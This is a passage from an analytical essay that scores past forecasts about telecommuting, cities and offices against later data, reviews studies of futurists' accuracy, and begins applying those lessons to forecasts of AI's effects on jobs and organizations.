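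Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, made predictions about work and daily life more than about cities, though he is often grouped with Gilder. In *Being Digital* (1995), he wrote that the coming age would "remove the limitations of geography" and that life would depend less and less on being in a particular place at a particular time. In another passage, collected by Elon University, he expected office work to become independent of location much sooner than brain surgery. He was right that office work would come first, but people who can work from anywhere may still choose to live in a city.

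Not every technology enthusiast predicted that cities would decline. In *From Places to Spaces*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, called the slogan "Geography is dead" only half true. He expected more and more business to move onto networks, but he also wrote that "cities will flourish".

The statistics of the early 1990s made Gilder's forecast look reasonable. Kotkin, in *Back to the Renaissance?*, reported that jobs outside metropolitan areas were growing almost twice as fast as jobs in major urban areas. Between 1990 and 1995, about a million native-born people left the New York area and another million left the Los Angeles area. In a 1991 Gallup poll, only 13 per cent of Americans said they wanted to live in a major urban area, down from 18 per cent in 1970. Kotkin thought it "all too conceivable" that many big cities would end up as little more than glorified villages.

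The migration figures were a poor basis for that fear because they counted native-born people who moved out. Meanwhile, immigrants were moving in and having children, and New York City gained almost 700,000 people over the decade.

### A dated forecast of sprawl

The most testable forecast came from Congress's research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment. *The Technological Reshaping of Metropolitan America* (1995) predicted how technology would affect different parts of the country over the next 10 to 20 years. It predicted that the outer suburbs would do best, and that the older inner suburbs and the parts of central cities outside the business district would do worst. Downtown would keep the complicated office work that needed meetings and lose the routine work. Most of the economy would stay in metropolitan areas, though perhaps in middle-sized ones instead of the largest and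 most expensive.

The agency based much of this on moves employers had already made. Between 1976 and 1986, 123,000 jobs had moved out of Manhattan, about 55 per cent of them to the suburbs of New York and New Jersey. Nationally, the suburbs' share of office space had risen from 25 per cent in 1970 to 57 per cent.

It also gave a good reason to doubt that the countryside would benefit. Computers let one large office do the work of many small branches, and companies tended to close the branches, which were mostly in small towns. When the insurer Aetna cut its claims offices from 55 to 22, nearly all the closures were in smaller cities. There were exceptions, such as Rosenbluth Travel, which moved a reservations centre with 200 employees from Philadelphia to Linton, a small town in North Dakota. But routine jobs like these were the easiest to automate, so a town that gained them might not keep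 them for long.

### The skyscraper and the suburb

The opposing forecasters began with the telephone because its effects were already known. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool edited the centenary collection *The Social Impact of the Telephone* (1977) and studied past predictions about the telephone. He concluded that it had helped produce both the skyscraper and the suburb. Before the telephone, a business had to be within walking distance of the firms it dealt with, so each trade crowded into a few streets. Afterwards, businesses could move to cheaper space on the twentieth floor or several miles out of town.

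The geographer Jean Gottmann made a similar argument in Pool's book. According to Moss, Gottmann saw the telephone as having a "dual impact". It freed offices from having to be next to the factories or warehouses they managed, and those offices then gathered in a few districts. An office that could leave the docks, for example, moved to Wall Street, where its bankers and lawyers were.

This argument explains the past well but is less useful as a forecast, because almost any pattern of growth would fit it. Gottmann seems to have accepted this. In a 1983 passage quoted by Mokhtarian, he wrote that the technology to overcome distance did not make the compact city obsolete, and that "it all depends on what people decide to do". Mokhtarian's own 1996 forecast was a little more definite. She expected metropolitan areas to keep growing and develop several centres, some smaller cities to become regional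 hubs, and a few people to move to the countryside.

The sociologist Saskia Sassen went further in *The Global City* (1991), a study of New York, London and Tokyo. She argued that the more widely companies scatter their factories and offices, the more work they create for a few cities. In her account, a company spread across many countries is harder to run, so its headquarters needs more help from lawyers, accountants, bankers and advertising agencies. These firms gather in the same few cities because they often work on the same deal under the same deadline. Sassen thought this would also divide those cities, because well-paid professionals rely on large numbers of badly paid cleaners, cooks and drivers.

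Moss gives the example of Charlotte, North Carolina, a much smaller city where NationsBank was based. The bank closed or sold more than 200 branches in 1996 as its customers moved to telephones and cash machines. Small towns lost bank offices, but Charlotte prospered as the headquarters of a bank that could now serve far more of the country. The city's population more than doubled between 1990 and 2020, although it also annexed some suburbs.

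### Gaspar and Glaeser's argument

Sassen explained why certain industries would stay in cities. The economists Jess Gaspar and Edward Glaeser asked whether better communication reduces the need to meet at all. They answered in *Information Technology and the Future of Cities* (1996, published in a journal in 1998) with a model in which people choose how many contacts to have and whether to deal with each one electronically or in person.

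In Gaspar and Glaeser's model, every meeting requires a trip, and cities exist because they make that trip shorter. Better telecommunications have two opposite effects. People handle some relationships electronically that they used to handle in person, so they need the city less. But contacts also become easier to make and keep up, so people have more of them, and some of the new ones lead to meetings.

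In the simplest terms,

relationships that involve meetings = all relationships × share that involve meetings

Suppose a consultant has 100 business contacts and meets half of them. Better technology then cuts the share she meets to 40 per cent. If she still has 100 contacts, she now meets 40 of them, and an office in the city is worth less to her. If e-mail has helped her find 30 more, she meets 52, and the office is worth more. The break-even point is 125 contacts. In the model, cities therefore gain only if the number of relationships grows enough to outweigh the fall in the share that need a meeting.

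Gaspar and Glaeser also modelled how people learn, and found that two-way communication works better than reading when ideas are complicated. If work becomes more complicated over time, a larger share of it will need conversation. Much of that conversation can happen by telephone, so this part of the argument supports cities only if people understand one another better in person.

They cited business travel, which had grown for 15 years while information technology spread. Moss adds that the number of conventions in the United States rose by 11 per cent between 1992 and 1995, partly because many were about information technology. Both increases are evidence against the idea that electronic contact was replacing meetings, but they are weaker evidence about cities. Air fares had fallen since deregulation in 1978 and the economy had grown, so travel would probably have risen anyway. Air travel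 also lets people live far apart and still meet. Some of the convention business went to Orlando and Las Vegas, neither of which is a major centre of finance or law.

Gaspar and Glaeser thought their evidence suggested that better telecommunications might increase the demand for cities and meetings, or at least would not reduce it much.

### Which cities grew before 2020

Census counts give the simplest test. London's figures are for one year later than the dates shown, except in the last column.

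| City population, millions | 1970 | 1990 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 7.9 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.5 |
| London | 7.5 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| San Francisco | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Boston | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Detroit | 1.51 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Cleveland | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Gilder's forecast failed in the cities where it should have held up best. New York, London, San Francisco and Boston had more of the "best and brightest", and better connections, than almost anywhere else, yet all four grew by between 18 and 30 per cent in the three decades after 1990. People still paid heavily to live in such cities. In 2019 a typical one-bedroom flat in San Francisco rented for about $3,700 a month, and the average job in Manhattan paid roughly twice the American average. Talented people did not fill the countryside either, and the population of American counties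 outside metropolitan areas fell slightly between 2010 and 2020.

The forecasts of sprawl did better. The population of the United States grew by a third between 1990 and 2020, while New York and San Francisco each grew by about a fifth, so their share of the national population fell. Most of the country's growth was in suburbs and in metropolitan areas such as Phoenix, Austin and Raleigh. Webber foresaw this in the early 1960s, and the Office of Technology Assessment was right about both the outer suburbs and the middle-sized cities.

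However, population understates demand for a city that builds few homes. When rents rise faster than the number of residents, as they did in San Francisco, more people want to live in the city than can find homes there. Zoning rules and house prices therefore caused part of the sprawl, and that part would have happened even without the internet.

The Office of Technology Assessment wrongly expected the older neighbourhoods around the richest downtowns to be weak for at least two decades. Brooklyn's population grew by almost a fifth between 1990 and 2020, and people there complained about rising rents. Corbett and Rebich describe the general pattern. A series of papers and books in the mid- to late 1990s predicted that the traditional city would dissolve, but instead run-down districts gentrified, property prices rose and traffic got worse.

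Webber made a similar mistake. According to Teitz, Webber did not foresee how much face-to-face contact would continue to matter, or how long the centres of the great world cities would remain dominant. Teitz partly excuses him by arguing that the skyscrapers of Shanghai and Mumbai belong to the worldwide networks Webber predicted. This is too generous, because if both suburbs and skyscrapers count as successes for a theory of spreading out, it is hard to see what could count as a failure.

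By 2013 Glaeser considered the question settled. In a column written after Yahoo called its home workers back to the office, he said the "technoprophets" had been as wrong as the people who once expected the telephone to stop cities from growing (quoted in Burgh Diaspora's *Flat World Urban Geography*, 2013).

### Why Detroit shrank

Some cities did lose a large share of their residents. Detroit's population fell by almost 60 per cent between 1970 and 2020, and Cleveland's fell by half. A theory of how cities fared has to explain these declines as well as New York's success.

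*Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?* (Glaeser and Ponzetto, 2008) offers one explanation of how falling communication costs can hurt cities that make goods while enriching cities that make financial products or software. Being close together used to help firms by making goods cheaper to ship and by helping ideas to spread. Better transport and communication weaken both advantages, so a carmaker no longer needs to be in Detroit and can build its next factory where land and labour cost less. But the same improvements let a firm sell a new idea all over the world, which makes ideas more valuable. If people have better ideas when they work near one another, the cities where they do so become more valuable too.

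This fits the history of American cities. Glaeser and Ponzetto list New York, San Francisco, Boston and Minneapolis as places that have thrived since the 1970s, mostly in finance, professional services and new technology. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise found that most declining metropolitan areas had depended on industries such as cars, steel and tyres.

But Glaeser and Ponzetto knew the outcome before they built the model, so it was never at risk of being wrong about those years. Detroit also faced problems that had little to do with cheap communication. Japanese carmakers took many of its customers, and many white residents left during decades of racial conflict. New York lost more than 800,000 people in the 1970s, when idea industries should already have been helping it. The theory probably explains some of the difference between the two cities, but nobody has shown how much.

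An average for all cities would be a poor test of Gilder's forecast because it would hide the differences between them. He was right that the industrial era had left some cities with more streets and houses than they needed, but wrong to expect the same of the places where people were designing the technology he admired.

### After 2020

Forecasts of urban decline returned during the pandemic. In August 2020 the investor and writer James Altucher declared New York City "dead forever", arguing that fast internet had finally made it unnecessary. By spring 2022 the median rent on a new lease in Manhattan had passed $4,000 a month for the first time.

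People had moved, but mostly not far. In *The Donut Effect of Covid-19 on Cities* (2021), Arjun Ramani and Nicholas Bloom used postal change-of-address records and Zillow property data to study where people and businesses went. In large American cities, households, businesses and rental demand shifted from the dense business districts to the suburbs, leaving a hollow center like a doughnut's. Ramani and Bloom found much less movement from large cities to small ones or to the countryside. They attributed this pattern to hybrid work, since somebody who has to be in the office three days a week can tolerate a longer commute but still has to live within reach of the office.

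Figures for the following years show the same pattern. The losses get smaller as the area gets larger.

| | New York | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Office space vacant, 2025 | about 15–22% in Manhattan, depending on the broker | about a third |
| City population, 2020 to 2024 | −3.7% | −5.3% |
| Metropolitan population, 2020 to 2024 | −0.7% | −2.1% |

Before the pandemic, only about 5 per cent of San Francisco's offices were empty. The value of offices has fallen too. In *Work From Home and the Office Real Estate Apocalypse*, Arpit Gupta, Vrinda Mittal and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh combined data on individual leases with the share prices of companies that own offices, and estimated that remote work had lowered the long-run value of New York's office buildings by roughly 40 per cent. The figure changed between versions of the paper, and it depends on how long investors expect remote work to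 last. The national share of days worked at home has barely changed since 2023, so the assumption that much remote work would persist looks sound. The best buildings lost far less value than the rest, because tenants who needed less space often moved to better buildings.

Housing recovered much faster than offices. Manhattan rents set further records in 2025. San Francisco rents fell by more than a fifth in 2020 and took about five years to return to near their old level. The growth of artificial intelligence companies helped late in that recovery, even though their founders could presumably have worked remotely. London, where home working is also common, had more people in 2024 than ever before.

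In their 2021 paper on why working from home would stick, Barrero, Bloom and Davis predicted that it would reduce spending in the centres of major cities by 5 to 10 per cent, because commuters would buy fewer lunches and drinks there. They were probably right that spending would fall, since office visits have stayed well below their old level. The size of the fall is harder to judge, because sales in a city centre also depend on tourists, residents and prices.

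### Early or wrong

Forecasters who expected technology to reduce demand for downtown offices were about 25 years early, in the sense that demand has since begun to fall for the reasons they gave. Many meetings that people once held in those offices now happen by video. In Gaspar and Glaeser's terms, the share of relationships that require meeting in person seems to have fallen faster than the number of relationships has grown, at least for everyday office meetings.

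Gilder's forecast still looks wrong for whole cities and their regions. It depends on many people being free to live anywhere, and few are. About 12 per cent of full-time American employees work entirely at home, while more than twice as many split their week between home and the office and so have to live within reach of it. A city with the national share of fully remote employees would lose 3 per cent of its full-time employees if a quarter of the remote group moved to the countryside. New York's population was also growing again by 2024, which would be unexpected if a long decline had just begun.

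The forecast would become more plausible if many more people worked fully remotely or if city tax revenue fell for a long time. Empty offices bring in less property tax, and if a city cuts train service and policing to make up the difference, residents have a reason to leave. That would be close to the "sheer rot" that Gelernter named as the one thing that could make cities obsolete.

Converting empty offices into housing can also bring residents to central districts that used to empty every evening. Developers have converted 25 Water Street, an office tower in Lower Manhattan, into about 1,300 flats. Most office buildings, however, are too deep or too expensive to convert.

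## Which methods and arguments did best

The table lists fifteen forecasts from the earlier sections by date. Those by Berezin, Albertson, Stoll, and Gaspar and Glaeser were sceptical. A dash means the forecaster gave nothing to score.

| Forecaster | Method | Claim | Direction | Size | Date | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academy of Engineering, 1969 | Technical potential | A fifth of workers could telecommute (read as a forecast for 2000) | Right | Worse than no change | Two decades early | Less driving: saved very little |
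| *Administrative Management*, 1970 | Opinion | Electronics largely replace office paper by 1980 | Wrong | Worse than no change | Decades early | – |
| Giuliano, 1975 | Consultant's judgement | Most record-handling electronic by 1990 | Right | No good measure | Probably early | Less paper: 20 years late |
| Pake, 1975 | Description of equipment | Files and mail on a desk terminal in 1995 | Right | Right for well-equipped offices | Right | – |
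| Berezin, 1975 | Historical analogy | Office change will take a long time | Right | – | – | – |
| Albertson, 1977 | Argument without numbers | Telecommunications unlikely to replace travel | Right | – | – | – |
| Toffler, 1980 | Technical potential | Much office work moves into the home | Right | – | – | Steadier communities: mixed |
| Department of Transportation, 1993 | Growth curve | 7.5–15 million telecommuters in 2002, at 3–4 days a week | Right | Right on people, far too high on days | Right on people | Less driving: low end of its range at best |
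| Gilder, 1995 | Extended a trend in technology | Death of cities | Wrong | – | – | Talent leaves for the countryside: wrong |
| Stoll, 1995 | Argument without numbers | Home workers will not replace offices | Right | – | – | – |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 | Employers' recent moves | Outer suburbs do best over 10–20 years | Right | – | Right | Older inner districts weaken: wrong near rich downtowns |
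| Gaspar and Glaeser, 1996 | Complements | Better telecommunications will not much reduce demand for cities | Right so far | – | – | More meetings: doubtful since 2020 |
| Cairncross, 1997 | Falling cost of calls | Location stops mattering to most business decisions | Wrong so far for trade | – | Open until 2050 | Small firms rival giants: mostly wrong |
| Mokhtarian, 1998 | Multiplicative model | 2.7% of workers telecommute on a given day | Right | Too low | – | Effect on traffic stays flat: probably wrong |
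| Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2021 | Survey of employers' plans | A fifth of working days stay at home | Right | Slightly low | Right | Higher productivity: unclear |

Twelve of the fifteen forecasters got the direction of change right, but four of those twelve only had to predict that home working would grow from almost nothing. Fewer were right about the size or date of the change. Ten forecasters also predicted its consequences, and none of those predictions was clearly right.

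These counts are not success rates, because the fifteen forecasts are a selection from those that people remembered, and most are about the United States. They are also far from independent, since seven concern home working or the travel it might save, and the pandemic changed most of those seven scores at once. Anyone scoring the forecasts also knows how things turned out, which makes it easy to be generous. For example, Berezin said only that change would take a long time, which almost any delay would have seemed to confirm.

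### What each method was good for

Counting the jobs that could move out of the office was a fairly good way to predict which jobs would eventually move, but a poor way to predict when. Blinder's 2007 list of jobs that could go abroad similarly identified work that people could do from a distance, but not where they would do it.

The growth curve predicted the number of telecommuters in 2002 well, but partly by luck, because the accurate end of the range came from arbitrarily halving one consultant's figures. Forrester made a similar forecast in 2009, using a far larger survey and looking only seven years ahead, but it missed badly.

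Mokhtarian's multiplicative model described its own decade best. Its errors are also more useful than a growth curve's, because readers can see which of the model's shares were wrong, while with a growth curve they can see only that the total was wrong.

A forecast based on historical analogy depends on which past cases the forecaster chooses. The Department of Transportation chose products that had already succeeded, while Berezin chose an earlier forecast that had failed. Her comparison was better because it allowed for failure. Two examples prove little, but a forecaster who looks only at products that caught on is likely to expect the same of new ones.

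Many expected replacements did not happen because of complements, where a new technology increases demand for the thing it was expected to replace. When Gilder was predicting the death of cities, reasoning about complements led Gaspar and Glaeser to a forecast that was right up to 2019. But this reasoning can support either result unless somebody measures how much demand the new technology removes and how much it adds. The balance can also change over time, as it did for office paper.

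Sellen and Harper handled that problem best in these cases by listing what had to improve before people would use less paper. They gave no date, so they were right only about the direction of change, but a company could have used their list to decide when to stop buying filing cabinets.

Pake correctly predicted 20 years ahead what his desk would be like in 1995, though he had the advantage of running the laboratory that was developing the equipment. Experts can also get the equipment wrong and its uses right. According to Pew Research Center, a 1982 report by the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group, predicted that teletext and videotex, which sent text to televisions or special terminals, would be fairly widespread by 1998. These services never caught on in the United States, but people used the internet to send messages, look things up and shop, as the report had predicted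 they would with teletext and videotex. The report also predicted much more work at home, especially by programmers, analysts and planners. It was right about who would do this but about two decades too early.

The highest-rated forecast in the table, by Barrero, Bloom and Davis, came from asking employees what their employers had planned, and it had to look only a year or two ahead. Asking employees is sensible when employers have already decided, but it would have been much less useful in 1975, when hardly any employer had a plan.

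### How the end date changes the ranking

Three of the forecasts of home working can be compared as shares of all working days spent at home. The academy's figure becomes 21 per cent, because it is a technical potential, the level reached if everyone who can telecommute does so every day. The Department of Transportation's becomes 5.5 per cent if 7.8 per cent of workers, the middle of its range, work at home 3.5 days out of five. Mokhtarian's future case was 2.7 per cent. The no-change baseline is 0.5 per cent, roughly the level in 1965 and in the department's estimate for 1992.

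The outcome was about 1.5 per cent in 2000, assuming 8.3 million employees telecommuted 1.2 days a week. It was 7 per cent in 2019 and about 28 per cent in 2025. The errors are in percentage points.

| Forecast | Share of days | Error in 2000 | Error in 2019 | Error in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy's potential (1969) | 21% | 19.5 | 14.0 | 7.0 |
| Department's growth curve (1993) | 5.5% | 4.0 | 1.5 | 22.5 |
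| Mokhtarian's future case (1998) | 2.7% | 1.2 | 4.3 | 25.3 |
| No change | 0.5% | 1.0 | 6.5 | 27.5 |

The forecast of no change was the most accurate in 2000, the growth curve in 2019 and the count of jobs in 2025. The order in 2025 is the reverse of the order in 2000. The academy's error was about 20 times the baseline's in 2000, twice the baseline's in 2019 and a quarter of it in 2025, although its coefficients were equally arbitrary throughout. As home working grew, the highest forecasts simply became the most accurate, so an arbitrary guess of 30 per cent made in 1969 would now be more accurate than any of them.

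The forecasts for 2025 rank the same whichever survey one uses, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics', whose lower figures imply about 15 per cent. The ranking for 2000 is less certain, because the government's housing survey implies 2.7 per cent of days, which would make Mokhtarian's forecast almost exactly right.

The academy's and the department's forecasts both did worse than a forecast of no change when judged in 2000, at or near their target dates. Mokhtarian gave no date for her future case, so it has to be judged against the latest figure, from 2025. She already knew that telecommuting had reached about 1.5 per cent of days. Her error was 95 per cent as large as the error from assuming it would stay at that level, so her forecast was barely an improvement.

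### Mistakes that recur

Forecasters were usually better at predicting what machines would do than how people would use them. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (Luu, 2022) gives an example from Patrick Dixon, a British writer on business trends. In 1998 Dixon correctly expected telephone lines to get cheaper, and concluded that by 2005 people would have a large number of them at home. Most people had no use for even a second line. Forecasters who predicted telework centres and empty cities also assumed that people would want what had become cheap.

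Electronic records and printed pages both increased for years, as did electronic contacts and business trips, and later home working and driving. Many forecasters had instead treated each pair as shares of a fixed total, so that more of one meant less of the other.

Forecasters also often expected a complete change when only a partial one happened. Most people who work at home still go to the office on some days, so offices have emptied more than the cities around them.

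The obstacles were usually known. By Tal's count, all twelve of the forecasts he compared on this point estimated how many people could telecommute, but only four estimated how many wanted to. Three more discussed this but left it out of their calculations. Using scenarios did not solve the problem. Tal suspects that officials given high, middle and low scenarios take the middle one as the most likely, even when the forecaster considers all three equally probable. If all three assume that everyone who can telecommute eventually will, the middle one is still too high.

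None of the pre-2020 forecasters in the table foresaw the pandemic, and it would be unfair to expect them to. But they could have noticed that the most common obstacle to home working, a manager's refusal, was also one of the easiest to remove. They could then have said that home working might stay rare for decades and jump if something overruled managers. This forecast would have been more accurate than any of the smooth curves, although it would have had no date.

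In *Failed technology futures*, Geels and Smit (2000) looked for pitfalls in closely related forecasts, those of how information and communication technology would affect traffic and transport. *Failed technology management* (van der Duin, Trott and Ortt, 2024) summarizes their main criticism as being that forecasters often overlook or misjudge the social changes a new technology requires. This fits home working very well. It also fits the paperless office, since the switch to electronic files depended on courts and government departments accepting them. It fits Gilder less well. He did expect an enormous social change, with the most talented people leaving the cities, but he was wrong to think they wanted to leave.

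Geels and Smit also argue that sweeping promises normally give way to sober assessments as a technology develops, because the promises themselves have an effect. High expectations for telework centres, for example, helped persuade governments to pay for them, and the empty desks then gave researchers evidence for lower forecasts. But the later, more sober view is not always more accurate. By 2002 the sober view was that the paperless office was a myth, but American offices had already begun to use less paper.

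Van der Duin and colleagues add another risk, that the problem may have gone away by the time the technology is ready to solve it. They call this "future technology myopia", and it partly applies to telecommuting. The oil crisis that first made telecommuting attractive to governments was over by the mid-1980s, when hardly anybody telecommuted, but traffic jams remained. Home working finally spread in response to a virus, a problem its promoters had not set out to solve.

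### The wider record of technology forecasts

Larger studies of old forecasts offer some check on these few cases. The best known concerns *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization. The book listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed the list with a panel of eight experts.

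*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how each expert rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", meaning "What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent of forecasts met this standard. Pervasive business use of computers was among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation was among the worst.

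Albright reports that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. He thinks this is because computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable before 1967 and continued to. The economist John Kay reached a similar view of the book, writing that anyone in 1966 who extended the past pace of change would have expected too much in nearly every field except electronics. He adds that automated grocery stores are technically feasible, "but we don’t want them".

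Many forecasts about computers in offices did badly, but computer forecasts did well on this list, probably because an innovation passes if it exists and people use it to some extent. By that standard telecommuting would have passed in 2000, when at least 8 million Americans did it, even though a forecast that it would take a fifth of workers off the road would have failed.

Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, and points to their second list, of "less likely" innovations, which they would have bet on at even odds, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, five to one in favour, is a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have thought the first hundred innovations likelier than that. They were right about 45 per cent of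 the time, roughly half as often as they expected. It is harder to say whether 45 per cent is good in itself, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same hundred items.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether nine characteristics of a forecast affected its accuracy in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Mullins, one of the four researchers, later put the sample at 300. Only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked made a statistically significant difference. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. However, forecasts based on consulting experts had the highest share of events that happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that consulting experts is best for predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best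 for predicting when.

The office forecasts support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Pake and Giuliano, both experts, predicted things that did happen. But quantitative methods were little help in predicting dates, except for the count of telecommuters in 2002. These methods probably predict timing well when a technology's growth depends on something measurable and steady, such as the price of a chip, but the growth of home working depended on whether employers allowed it.

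Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, but every clear timing error in the table above was to expect an event too early. One explanation is that people remember the bold forecasts. Another is that most of these forecasts could come true only if millions of people changed how they worked, whereas many technology forecasts come true once somebody builds a device.

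New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a larger follow-up, in which analysts collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. They considered 2,092 specific enough to assess, but could check only 1,055 against later evidence. Six of the eight methods did significantly better than random guessing, and extending numerical trends did best. A good method therefore made a forecast more likely to be right, but the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate.

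Forecasts that look ten years or more ahead are even harder to assess. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to measure their accuracy and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from past forecasting exercises. Many forecasts were too imprecise to judge, and the evidence needed to check the precise ones was often missing.

### Two verdicts on futurists

In 2022 two writers assessed the records of well-known futurists and came to opposite conclusions. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky worked with Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and contractors rated each prediction as correct,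 incorrect or ambiguous/near miss. Of the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and were rated either correct or incorrect, 44 per cent of Asimov's, 47 per cent of Clarke's and 32 per cent of Heinlein's were correct.

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of futurists and counted a prediction as correct only if it came true as written. By that standard, the inventor Ray Kurzweil was right 7 per cent of the time (4 out of 59), the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and Dixon 10 per cent. Luu found Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) mostly too vague to score. One of its clearer predictions was that loose, temporary teams would replace bureaucracy between 1995 and 2020. Luu wrote that managers at some companies do give fewer orders, but that other companies use new technology to watch their staff more closely than ever.

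The scoring rules explain only a little of the gap. Luu objects that Karnofsky leaves out near misses instead of counting them as wrong. But even if everything in the ambiguous category counted as wrong, which is harsher than Luu proposes, Asimov would fall to 35 per cent, Clarke to 40 and Heinlein to 28, still several times Kurzweil's score. The rest of the gap must come from how strictly the raters read each sentence and which forecasters they chose. Luu says he would have refused to score some predictions that Arb marked correct, such as one that something "may well" happen, because nothing could have proved it wrong.

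Kurzweil is the only person whom Karnofsky and Luu both discuss, and they disagree about how well volunteers' ratings show his 1999 predictions for 2019 held up. Karnofsky reports that ratings of false or weakly false outnumbered ratings of true or weakly true by almost three to one, and calls Kurzweil's overall record somewhere between mediocre and fine. Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction and found that only 3 of 105 were plainly true. Luu's approach is better because each volunteer rated only some of the predictions, so adding up all the ratings gives extra weight to the predictions with the most raters.

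Whether one of Clarke's predictions came true depends on how it is read. In 1964 he said that in perhaps 50 years a man could conduct his business from Tahiti or Bali just as well as from London. Arb marked it correct, and Karnofsky assumes that Clarke was talking about business calls. Clarke was right about the equipment, and impressively early. But it is doubtful that a man could do business just as well from Tahiti, which is at least ten hours behind London, because he would miss most of the London working day and any business lunches.

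Arb's scores can also be used to test whether capability is easier to predict than use, because its raters separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting one group's results from the total gives the hit rate for the other.

| Writer | What technology could do | How it would affect the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
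| Asimov | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
| Heinlein | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |

All three did better on the technology itself than on society. Some of the numbers are small, and the predictions about society may have been harder in other ways, but the result agrees with the record of forecasts about offices.

Luu thinks the better forecasters did well because they knew their field in detail and studied their own mistakes. He says the futurists he scored applied one or two big ideas to subjects they barely knew. His examples of good forecasters are the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s. He admits that he picked them from memory because they had been right, so they can't be used to estimate how often knowledgeable people are wrong.

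The office forecasts partly support his view. Pake, Mokhtarian, and Sellen and Harper knew their subjects in detail and did well, while Gilder applied one big idea to cities and did badly. But Nilles, who knew more about telecommuting than almost anybody, forecast 15 million telecommuters for 2002, nearly twice the best count of employees who telecommuted.

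## What the record implies for forecasts of AI in organizations

People who forecast how AI will change organizations mostly use methods that earlier forecasters used for telecommuting. Some count the tasks that AI could do, some extrapolate from trends in its abilities, and some ask experts. The heads of AI companies also make predictions, as telephone companies and makers of office machines once did.

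### Where the forecasts come from

Researchers returned to counting jobs in 2023, when Eloundou, Manning and colleagues published *GPTs are GPTs*. Using a government list of the tasks in each American occupation, people and an AI model judged whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time each task took without making the result worse. The paper estimated that about 80 per cent of workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks met this test, and about 19 per cent had jobs in which at least half did.

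The result is an AI exposure score, an estimate of the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. One version is

exposure = share of tasks the model speeds up alone + ½ × share it speeds up only with extra software

Suppose a bookkeeper has 20 tasks. The model alone speeds up 3 of them, and would speed up 8 more with extra software. Each of those 8 counts as half a task, so the score is (3 + 4) ÷ 20, or 35 per cent. The half weight allows for the cost of the extra software, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement, much like the halving in the forecasts of 1969 and 1993. Eloundou and colleagues stated that they were not predicting when firms would adopt the technology, so their scores measure technical potential.

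Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), in *Working with AI*, came closer to measuring adoption. They studied 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot to see what kinds of work people brought to it. Still, a conversation about a contract does not show how much time it saved the lawyer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, cite both studies as evidence that software developers are among the workers most exposed to AI.

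In 2023 Joseph Briggs of the investment bank Goldman Sachs and a colleague estimated from exposure figures that AI might replace about 7 per cent of American jobs. His newer figure is one worker in 11, or 9 per cent, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. Briggs thinks most of the layoffs will probably not come until a recession, because companies have usually delayed cuts from automation until downturns.

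In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) instead extended a trend. They timed skilled people on software tasks, then found the length of task that an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, completes with a 50% success rate. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and was roughly 50 minutes in early 2025. At the same rate, it would reach a month of work, about 167 hours, after 7.6 more doublings, in the second half of 2029. This forecast doesn't depend on a guess about an upper limit, but it covers only what agents can do on test tasks, so an employer planning next year's staff would need several other numbers too.

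Expert panels' answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines could outperform people. The researchers gave even odds of this by 2047 for every task, but not until 2116 for every occupation, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. Both questions were about feasibility, so neither answer is a forecast of adoption.

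The boldest forecasts come from company leaders. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Two months earlier he had predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. Amodei sells the technology he makes forecasts about, much as LINK Resources and Forrester sold research on the subjects of their forecasts. But he also sees new models before most people do, and a similar early view of new technology at Xerox helped Pake forecast well in 1975.

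### Forecasts that name a date

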